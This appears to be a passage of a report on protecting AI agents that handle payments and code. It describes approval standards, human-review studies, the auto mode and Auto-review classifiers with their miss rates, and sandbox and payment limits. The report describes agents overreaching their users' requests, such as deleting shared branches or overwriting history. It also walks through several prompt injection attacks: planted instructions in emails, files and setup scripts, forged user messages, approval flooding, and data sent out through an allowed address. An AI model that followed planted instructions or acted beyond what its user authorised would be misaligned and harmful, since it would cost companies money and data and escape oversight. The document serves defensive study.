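The payment service still needs a way to check what the officer approved. Many companies handle permissions between programs with OAuth, a family of standards in which one program presents a token to another to prove what it is allowed to do. An ordinary token may let the assistant use the officer's whole payment account until the token expires, which is far more than the officer meant to allow.

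Two extensions can narrow this. With OAuth Token Exchange, the assistant swaps proof of the officer's login for a new token that can record both identities, so the payment service can tell that the assistant is acting for the officer. Rich Authorization Requests let a program describe the permission it wants in detail. Suppose the supplier says on the phone that it hasn't changed banks. The officer rejects the payment, and the assistant proposes one to the old account. The permission for that payment could include these fields:

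```
"type": "payment_initiation",
"instructedAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "18400.00"},
"creditorName": "Harlow Packaging",
"creditorAccount": {"sortCode": "00-14-27", "number": "53310872"}
```

The payment service compares these fields with the payment it receives and refuses the payment if they don't match. As Biometric Update points out, neither standard settles what a person may delegate. The company has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it. The payment service must also keep a record of used tokens, because neither extension limits a token to one use.

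### Standards for agent payments

Kodathala and colleagues compare several newer designs made specifically for agents. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs the contents of a shopping cart after seeing them on a trusted screen, or signs limits in advance for purchases made while they are away. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent (2026) records what the user authorised as a chain of signed limits. Microsoft's design for its Agent Governance Toolkit ties each approval to a digest and does not accept a language model's output as human approval.

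A 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, combines OAuth with ways of identifying agents. It refers to CIBA for human confirmation, an existing standard that sends the request to the user's own device. Companies already use CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests to have users approve agents' actions one at a time. But the requesting program supplies the details the user sees, and the user doesn't sign them. If the agent can influence that program, the officer may again approve a false description.

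These designs are better at binding an approval to a specific action than at showing the person what they are approving. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2 and Microsoft's implementation already bind approvals well, and that most successful attacks on existing designs misled the person through what appeared on the screen. They also cite an analysis of AP2 which argues that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

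### How much a better request helps

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, with 20 people in each group. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them dangerous.

| What people saw | Approved dangerous requests | Approved harmless requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
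| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People who saw more information approved far fewer dangerous requests and only slightly fewer harmless ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more cautious. The effect of organising the facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last two groups differed by 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse).

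These people caught far more than Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers were busy writing code, while these people were there to review requests, half of which were dangerous. A finance officer at the end of a long day is probably more like the testers.

### When the approver doesn't read it or can't judge it

Even with the best of the four versions of the request, people approved almost a quarter of the dangerous requests. An accurate screen doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, and it can't provide information the company doesn't have. The officer can read both account numbers carefully and still not know whether the supplier has changed banks.

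Sending fewer requests should leave more time for each one. Labels can greatly reduce the number of requests, but the tests by Kolluri and colleagues don't show whether people then review more carefully. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes more likely to approve with each request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every consequential action needed approval and in 31% when only amounts and new payees needed it. In the second case, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. Which policy did better depended on how quickly the researchers assumed people tire, so this is weak support for asking less often.

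A compromised agent can also send extra requests in the hope that the person gives in. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven frameworks, none of which limited such requests. ASU allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. These limits reduced the success rate of flooding a simulated approver from 100% to between 45% and 60%. Flooding still worked because each new request gave the approver another chance to make a mistake.

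The evidence is stronger for making checks easier. In the HAT-Lab experiment, warnings helped most where people could check the problem at a glance. When a supplier's bank account changes, the useful check is a phone call, which the screen can make easier by showing the supplier's phone number. The company could also hide the last four digits of the new account number until the officer types in the digits the supplier reads out. The officer couldn't complete that step just by clicking, but nobody seems to have tested it with agents' requests.

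People also seem to read plans more closely than permission prompts, so the plan is a good place for the officer to add a limit such as "pay only accounts already on file". Software can enforce that limit, or quote it on a later request, as Hossain and colleagues do. Their study doesn't show how much the quotation helps by itself, because the people who saw it also saw the full log.

A second approver helps if the two people make different mistakes. If each approves 24.2% of dangerous requests, as in the best group above, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would approve only about 6%. They would also both approve only 74% of harmless requests, so someone would have to follow up on about one in four of those. If they read the same misleading screen and miss the same things, they would still both approve close to 24% of dangerous requests. People may also check less carefully when they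 know a colleague will check too.

None of the user studies described so far had two people judge the same request, so the benefit of adding a second approver to agents' requests is unknown. The two incidents suggest that what the second person does matters more than the extra signature. Bybit's executives all relied on the same altered page, whereas the student who challenged the Mythos 5 agent ran the code himself. In the payment case, a second approver who looks at the same screen adds very little unless they also ring the supplier.

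## Can a second model replace the approver?

A second approver could also be a model, which doesn't get tired and can judge a payment without reading the note that misled the officer. Claude Code now uses one by default. In Anthropic's auto mode, an action classifier decides most calls that used to wait for a person.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might try something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user wanted to finish the job, misjudge what a command will affect, follow planted instructions, or pursue a harmful goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overreach and honest mistakes because its staff had recorded real cases of both. One agent, for example, misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code project. But the classifier doesn't need to know the reason for an action to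 block it.

### What happens to each action

Most actions never reach the classifier. The software first applies the user's rules, which can allow, forbid or require approval for particular commands. It then lets through read-only actions and edits to files inside the project, which a developer can review and undo later. The classifier still checks edits to sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, and nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

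A separate probe scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it warns the agent to distrust the content and go back to what the user asked for. The suspicious text stays in the model's input, so the agent may still obey it.

The classifier judges each remaining action in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without any reasoning and is instructed to block if in doubt. Allowed actions run immediately. If the answer is to block, the classifier reviews the same material in a second stage, this time reasoning before it decides. Only the few doubtful actions go through this slower stage.

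Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by its effect, not its wording. If the agent saves a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should judge the program. Some of Anthropic's rules, such as the ban on sending sensitive data outside, apply whatever the user says. Others don't apply if the user has specifically asked for the action. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but a direct request to overwrite it on a particular branch does.

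A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer method instead of a way around the block. The user usually doesn't have to do anything. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval requests again. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes.

In an unattended run, no person is available to approve actions. In the March 2026 design, the software ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to more recent Anthropic documentation, the software still blocks the action but lets the agent continue, so a compromised agent can keep trying other actions.

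### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and a file of standing instructions for the project. The software removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls. If auto mode handled the payment case, the classifier would read "settle this week's invoices" and a call with a payee, an amount and an account number. It would not see the supplier's email or the note about a routine change.

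Leaving out the explanations stops the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Leaving out the results keeps planted text away from the classifier, since that text usually arrives in a file or web page. When Anthropic tested a classifier that read everything, it did worse on the company's collection of overreaching actions. A classifier that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

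With this design, the classifier often can't tell where a value came from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that cancels a computing job the user never named. The agent may have found the job's number in a search or made it up, and the classifier can't tell which. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better resistance to planted text. The limitation matters little for many coding actions. For example, sending a project's passwords to an unknown address is wrong whoever suggested it.

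The loss is much larger for payments. The legitimate call and the fraudulent one differ only in the digits of the account number, so a classifier would probably block both or allow both, depending on how strict it is. Trust labels are a better basis for this decision because they record that the new number came from an email.

Anthropic has since used ordinary software to restore some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. A payment product could likewise check whether an account is in the supplier file and give its classifier the result.

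Hostile text could still reach the classifier in two ways. If the officer pastes a supplier's email into a message, the classifier reads the email as part of what the user said. The classifier also reads the project's instruction file. Anthropic ignores classifier settings stored inside a project because someone else's project could otherwise bring its own permissions, but the instruction file can come with the project too.

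### When one agent delegates to another

A coding agent often gives part of a job to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its assignment where a user's message would normally go. A classifier that looked only at the subagent's session would treat the assignment as the user's request, even if the main agent had invented it or followed instructions in a malicious file. The classifier therefore judges and can refuse the assignment before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the assignment with what the user asked for.

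Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the usual checks. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the subagent's actions and report, because planted text may have taken control of it partway through. If the classifier finds a problem, the main agent still gets the report, with a warning at the top.

The check at the end is weaker than the one at the start because the subagent has already acted and the main agent may ignore the warning. Discarding the report would be safer, but every false alarm would then waste an honest subagent's work.

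### How often the classifier was wrong in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In each of the 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
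| Misses on real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed 95% of the false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage had stopped. To see why Anthropic accepted this, suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would block about nine of the ten dangerous ones and 850 harmless ones, so roughly one blocked action in 90 would be dangerous. The two stages together would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so roughly one in six would be dangerous.

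False alarms also count towards the limit of twenty refusals, which brings the person back. An agent doing only harmless work would reach that limit about every 235 actions with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, or about every 5,000 with a rate of 0.4%.

The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. It may also be too low, since the collection leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier ran on an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, which may do better.

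### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might decide to overwrite the change's history. The classifier identifies the command as destructive but allows it because the user's request seems to cover it. It can also treat one earlier approval as permission for a similar action later.

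Standing permissions have the same weakness. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. Its later documentation sets narrower rules for approvals that users give in conversation. The user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, and the approval normally covers one action. How far these rules have lowered the 17% is unclear, because the classifier still has to judge whether a sentence meets them.

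Users can also set limits in conversation, such as by telling the agent not to upload anything until they have looked at it. The classifier blocks actions that break such a limit, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. However, the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation before each decision. When a conversation grows long, the software shortens it and may drop the message that set the limit, which doesn't happen to a rule in the settings file.

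### Attacks designed to beat the classifier

The March tests didn't include attackers who were studying the classifier's weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, looked for those weaknesses in a two-week trial for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, so the classifier had to judge dangerous actions whether or not a real agent would have proposed them.

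Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested it with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Among these, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

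That total includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so it probably overstates the improvement a little. If the miss rate on unseen attacks had also started at 12%, the changes would have lowered it to about 8%. Most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers real work, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. It also includes only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how common such harm is overall.

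### How OpenAI's version works

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to do something the sandbox doesn't allow. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as replacing the reviewer without granting new permissions, since the sandbox's limits stay the same.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
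|---|---|---|
| What skips review | Reading, edits inside the project, and commands the user's rules allow | Actions the sandbox already permits |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row, or twenty in a session | Three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of one turn |
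| What happens at the limit | The user gets approval requests | Codex stops the turn |

OpenAI made the opposite choice and usually shows the reviewer relevant tool results, which gives it a better chance of detecting that an account number came from an email. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. But the planted text and the agent's account of its work can both influence the reviewer. The reviewer does not see the agent's private reasoning.

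If the user disagrees with a refusal, they can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes through the reviewer again, which sees the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. With manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

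In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. They also report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

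### Why none of 720 attacks succeeded

Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products in July 2026. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or data theft. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded.

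Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without the classifier. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

In the same test, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and no reviewer. With Auto-review, 42 succeeded. The sandbox and the reviewer together stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

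The comparison between companies calls for caution. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. The testers developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, and attacks developed against GPT-5.6 Sol or the newer Claude models might have worked differently. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

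*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains the general problem with such scores: a model that ignores planted text never proposes the attacker's action, so nobody learns whether the defence would have allowed it. The paper's program, also called Ajar, tests the defence on actions that the agent never proposed and records which ones it would permit. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise a regular rent payment. Ajar tests whether the defence allows that change and whether it would also let the agent redirect a different regular payment to an attacker.

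Sharma and colleagues tried this on five defences, including auto mode. They found that neither the rate of successful attacks nor the number of completed tasks predicted how many unnecessary actions a defence would allow. The results also changed when they used a different model to make the decisions, and even when they asked a defence the same questions twice. A company should therefore repeat such tests whenever it changes the model that reviews its agents' actions.

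Apollo's trial is closer to this approach because its attacks reached the classifier directly. The trial's 7% miss rate is a better guide to the classifier's own strength than the result of zero in 720, though Apollo's attacks were probably harder than most of what the classifier processes in ordinary use.

### Willison's objection

Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he worries about deliberate attacks. Even in Anthropic's comparison with human testers, the classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands. He would "like to see more independent confirmation" before he accepts that Anthropic has solved prompt injection for its coding agent.

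He gives the example of a software package whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a helper program that secretly steals data. Developers run setup programs all the time, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could detect the malicious one. The default rules might help a little, because they block some commands that download and run code. But they allow packages that the project already lists, and the classifier can't determine from a command's text what an unfamiliar program will do.

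A miss rate matters more when someone is trying to exploit it. An honest agent that makes a dangerous mistake usually does so once, but an attacker can try again. If the classifier misses each attempt with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the classifier misses 7% of attacks and each attempt is independent, at least one of twenty attempts will get through 77% of the time. The limit on refusals helps, since three in a row bring the person back. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because the classifier tends to refuse similar actions for similar reasons. But an attacker can buy Claude Code, find an attack that works on their own computer, and only then send it to a victim.

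The attacker must also get the agent to propose the action, and the July results suggest that this has become difficult with current models. Willison looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if an attack succeeded. A sandbox removes some of that access, and its restrictions don't depend on a model recognising the attack.

### Which decisions stay with a person

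Anthropic doesn't claim that the classifier can replace a careful reviewer. It recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers depend on). In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. Anthropic aimed auto mode mainly at people who would otherwise switch off the checks.

Customers interviewed in Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) already divide the work this way. An engineer at Gusto turns auto mode off when he works on live systems and checks each call himself. Managers and engineers at two other companies use auto mode daily but want to approve messages to colleagues themselves. Vorwerck wrote the article for Anthropic's website, so these are probably among its more satisfied customers.

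Gusto also reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is effective. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many refusals were correct. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

Users can keep particular decisions for themselves by setting a rule that always requires their approval before a certain command runs. The rule applies before the classifier, but it matches the command's text, so it may not trigger if the agent writes the command another way. An organisation can also mark some connected tools as always requiring approval. If a company did this for a payment tool, each payment would go to the officer without passing through the classifier.

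### How far the default has spread

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview for business teams (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirms that it became the default for individual and team plans on 14 August. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the default for large organisations and for people using Claude Code through cloud providers.

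By late 2026 auto mode had become the default on every plan and provider for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Automated runs with no chosen mode still start in manual mode, in which the software denies any action that needs approval and hasn't received it. Sessions in organisations with special settings for US health-privacy law also start in manual mode. Users can choose another default, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

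Anthropic also announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. This takes the classifier beyond software development, but the figures Anthropic published in August come from Claude Code. A developer can usually restore an earlier version of code, whereas a payment or a sent email may be impossible to take back.

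## What limits the damage if both model and person are deceived?

A company often can't get a payment back, so it needs limits that hold even when the assistant and the officer both believe the fraudster. Security teams call this approach assuming breach. An author from the security firm Sophos writes in SC Media that companies adopted it for malware about a decade ago, when they stopped trying to block every malicious program and began restricting what one could reach. The author wants companies to treat language models the same way.

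### Why some deception will succeed

An honest email and a fraudulent one can be identical. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that believes such claims will pay out on false ones, but an agent that ignores them will turn down refunds the head really did approve.

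The proof compares two situations in which the agent observes exactly the same things, including the results of every check it can make. The action is appropriate in the first situation, but an attacker has invented the evidence in the second. The agent therefore acts with the same probability *q* in both. It carries out the attack with probability *q* and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. For example, an assistant that refuses 95% of fraudulent bank changes would also refuse 95% of the honest changes that look the same.

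The proof doesn't establish that such a pair of situations always exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify, and a phone call to the supplier would distinguish the two emails. But each check can resolve only some claims, and attackers can keep inventing claims it doesn't cover.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how readily a model accepts invented evidence. Their email assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its user had not authorised it to send anything. An attacking model rewrote its emails for up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts, using feedback on which false claims the assistant had accepted. The attacking model got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user.

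Real attackers rarely get such feedback from a victim's assistant, but the emails written against Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on three models from OpenAI and Google, 63% to 93% of the time. All these models have successors, and Anthropic's newer models resisted nearly every attack in the July test by Trajectory Labs. The email assistant also had no trust labels, which would have left the decision to a person.

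OpenAI reaches a similar practical conclusion by comparing agents with customer-service staff. A company lets its staff give refunds to customers, some of whom lie or make threats. The company gives staff rules but expects some to be misled anyway, so its software limits how much a customer can receive. OpenAI recommends placing an agent under the same controls that a person in its job should have. It reports that this works well but gives no figures.

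An email that deceives one AI assistant is likely to deceive other copies of the same model, whereas a second clerk might catch a lie that fooled the first. A company that runs fifty payment assistants on one model therefore needs a limit on their combined spending as well as on each assistant's.

### At most two powers out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for a design. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

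- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs the assistant to read the spam, open the inbox and send an email, so removing any one of these abilities stops it. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

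Meta's rule builds on what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. *Agentic security*, Amazon Web Services' summary of guidance it wrote with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns against the same combination. Meta's rule also covers changes to a system, which matters for payments because a fraudulent payment does harm without leaking any data.

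The payment assistant has all three properties. It reads outside emails, has access to the company's orders and supplier records, and can move money through its payment tool. The company can split the job in two ways.

The first way to limit the damage is to take away the assistant's power to pay. The assistant reads the emails and the company's records and lists the invoices. Ordinary software pays those whose account number matches the supplier file, and a person handles the rest. The fraudulent invoice appears on the list, but the software doesn't pay it because its account number doesn't match. An officer could still release the payment if they believed the email.

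The second way is to separate reading from paying, as in the dual-model pattern. One agent reads the emails, has no access to company records and returns only an order number. A second agent, which never sees the emails, pays that order using the amount and account in the company's own records.

The second split fails if the first agent can pass on free text, because the attacker's words would then reach the agent that pays. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that this can increase the risk if the receiving agent trusts another agent's output more than a raw web page or email.

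Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the path of the attack. For example, an agent may browse the internet first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But once the payment assistant has read the supplier's email, it should not gain the payment tool until a new session starts without the email.

The rule's weak point is that human approval counts as compliance. A company could satisfy it with an officer who approves everything, and Meta itself notes that a compliant design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

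### Limits that software enforces

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher deceived a person and a model with one email. The researcher asked a colleague to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, and the colleague did. Along with routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeats. A check on the user's intentions couldn't help, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have prevented this.

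Writing such limits into the agent's instructions is not enough. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes the SANS and AWS guidance of September 2026: "The model is never the control". NVIDIA argues that the agent's own application is also the wrong place for the main limits. The application can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't see what other programs that command launches. The operating system can restrict all of those programs.

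NVIDIA considers three limits mandatory for coding agents. The first blocks network connections except to known destinations. This stops a compromised agent from sending secrets to an attacker's server and stops the attacker from taking remote control of the machine.

The second blocks writing to files outside the workspace, the folder the agent is working in. Some files elsewhere on a computer run automatically, for instance whenever the user opens a terminal. If an agent could change those files, it could plant a program that later runs outside the sandbox.

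The third protects the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace. These files can contain permissions and commands that run automatically, so an attacker who changes them can loosen the agent's other limits. NVIDIA requires the user to make such changes by hand rather than approve them within the tool, so a misleading approval request achieves nothing. An agent can also run code before the user has agreed to anything, and Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code doing this. In the most direct case, a downloaded project contained settings that took effect before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project.

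The limits on files and on the network depend on each other. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains, an agent with open network access can leak any file it can read, and an agent that can change system files can escape the sandbox and get network access that way.

Keeping credentials away from the agent stops an attacker from stealing them. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent works with a limited credential, and a separate program outside the sandbox checks each request to the code-hosting service before adding the real one. The Sophos author points out that if the outside program adds the password without checking the address, a compromised agent that writes the whole request can have the password sent to the attacker. The author recommends tools with a fixed destination, where the agent chooses only the tool and a few values. AWS also describes temporary credentials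 that a company can restrict for each tool, so that a stolen one gives access to less and soon expires.

The last limit is default refusal, in which software rejects every tool call that a policy doesn't explicitly allow. The SANS and AWS guidance calls this the most critical design pattern for securing agents. It protects against tools and combinations of actions that nobody thought to forbid. The guidance also recommends filtering data by the user's permissions before it reaches the model. If the finance officer can't open the payroll records, a supplier's email can't make the officer's assistant reveal them.

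### When the allowed route is the problem

The network limit on Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, worked as designed but still let data out. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for Anthropic's services. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The limit allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's address, which the product needs to run.

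Anthropic had treated its list of allowed addresses as a list of safe places, but it now treats each entry as permission to do anything that anyone can do at that address. It fixed the flaw with a program that lets through only requests carrying the session's own credential. The failure was in software Anthropic had written, not in the older, widely used isolation software.

Sandboxes can also cover less than their users expect. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools and connected tool servers still run directly on the user's machine.

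The payment assistant has the same difficulty as Cowork because its job requires a connection to the payment service. A limit on destinations can't block the fraudulent payment without also blocking honest ones when both go to the same service. The company therefore needs limits on the payment itself.

### Limits on the payment

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a payment service should enforce payment thresholds itself. The guide also defines the maximum completed effect as the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The table applies four limits to the £18,400 payment, assuming the assistant and the officer have both accepted the false account number.

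| Limit | What happens to the payment | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of £20,000 a day | It goes through | Another theft the next day |
| Payment only to accounts on file | The payment service refuses it | An attack on the supplier file |
| Two-day delay for new accounts | It waits, and staff can cancel it | The theft, if nobody learns anything new in time |
| Backups the agent can't reach | It goes through | The company can restore altered records but not the money |

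A daily payment cap high enough for honest invoices won't stop this fraud, because the attacker copied a real invoice, but it does limit repeated theft. If the cap is *D* and the company discovers the fraud after *t* days, it can lose at most *D* × *t*. The real supplier may not complain until its invoice is overdue, which could take thirty days. With a daily cap of £20,000, the company could lose £600,000 by then. A separate cap of £1,000 a month on total payments to new accounts would reduce that loss to £1,000, but a supplier that really had changed banks would have to wait for most of its money.

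Paying only accounts on file is the strongest of the four limits against this fraud. It makes the supplier file as sensitive as a coding agent's configuration files, so the company should protect it the same way, by giving the assistant no means of changing it, even with the officer's approval. The limit also does not check whether a payment belongs to the task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may be acceptable, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

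A delay helps only if it brings in new information, since an officer who believed the email on Monday will probably still believe it on Wednesday. The company could use the time to notify the supplier through the contact details it had on file before the change. If the supplier replies that it hasn't changed banks, staff can cancel the payment, but they have to do so at the payment service, because stopping the assistant doesn't recall an instruction it has already sent. Nobody seems to have measured how much fraud such a delay would catch when agents prepare the payments.

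The SANS and AWS guidance also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. They could stop a sudden run of payments, but one invoice of the usual size would look normal. Rules based on an agent's usual behaviour also take time to set up, and the guidance suggests collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning them.

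Backups can help undo other harm a compromised assistant might do, such as altering order records or deleting the emails that show what happened. The guidance specifies copies that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't open, since otherwise the agent could destroy the backup along with the original. Cowork has an option that lets the agent edit the files in a folder but not delete them. That probably offers little protection without a backup, because an agent can ruin a file by overwriting it.

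### How many requests a sandbox removes

Sandboxes reduce the number of approval requests because the agent can act freely inside them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports a smaller effect for the code editor Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

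Both figures come from companies describing their own products, and neither company explains how it made the comparison. The measures also differ, since one counts prompts and the other counts how often an agent stops. About a third of requests to Cursor's agents on supported systems run in the sandbox. If developers use the sandbox mainly for simpler work, that accounts for part of the 40%.

Neither company reports whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. They might, since testers in Anthropic's coding study caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. But the remaining requests are riskier on average. When agents in Cursor ask to leave the sandbox, it is most often to reach the internet, which is also how stolen data would get out.

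### What the limits cost

Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because every new capability needs configuring. Haugland found that many commands need unexpected privileges even for routine tests, so a simple sandbox would break ordinary work. Cursor's agents tended to repeat a blocked command unchanged until the company changed its software to show which limit had blocked it. Isolation can also interfere with other defences. When companies tried Cowork, their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the enclosed environment where Cowork ran.

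Tight limits can lower security if people work around them. The Sophos author has seen trial projects fail because the agents had too little freedom to be useful, and OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push staff towards tools their employer doesn't oversee. In the payment case, an assistant that can pay only accounts on file can't pay a new supplier until someone adds its account. If that takes a week, staff may start paying urgent invoices by hand, using the account numbers in the emails, including the fraudster's.

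Every exception also brings back a decision that someone can get wrong. NVIDIA deals with this by sorting actions into tiers. Nobody can approve access to the most sensitive files, the agent works freely in its own folder, and a short list permits other actions it regularly needs. The user decides everything else case by case. Anthropic adds that administrators should set a limit the user can't lift when approving an exception takes expertise the typical user doesn't have.

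A company has to make exceptions for new bank accounts, because suppliers do change banks. If the officer can override the payment service's refusal from the approval screen, the same mistaken click as before would let the fraud succeed. The company can instead leave out the override and have other staff update the supplier file after phoning the supplier on its old number. The assistant would then pay whatever account is on file. Those staff could still make a mistake, but they would act on the supplier's answer and would never need to read the assistant's note.

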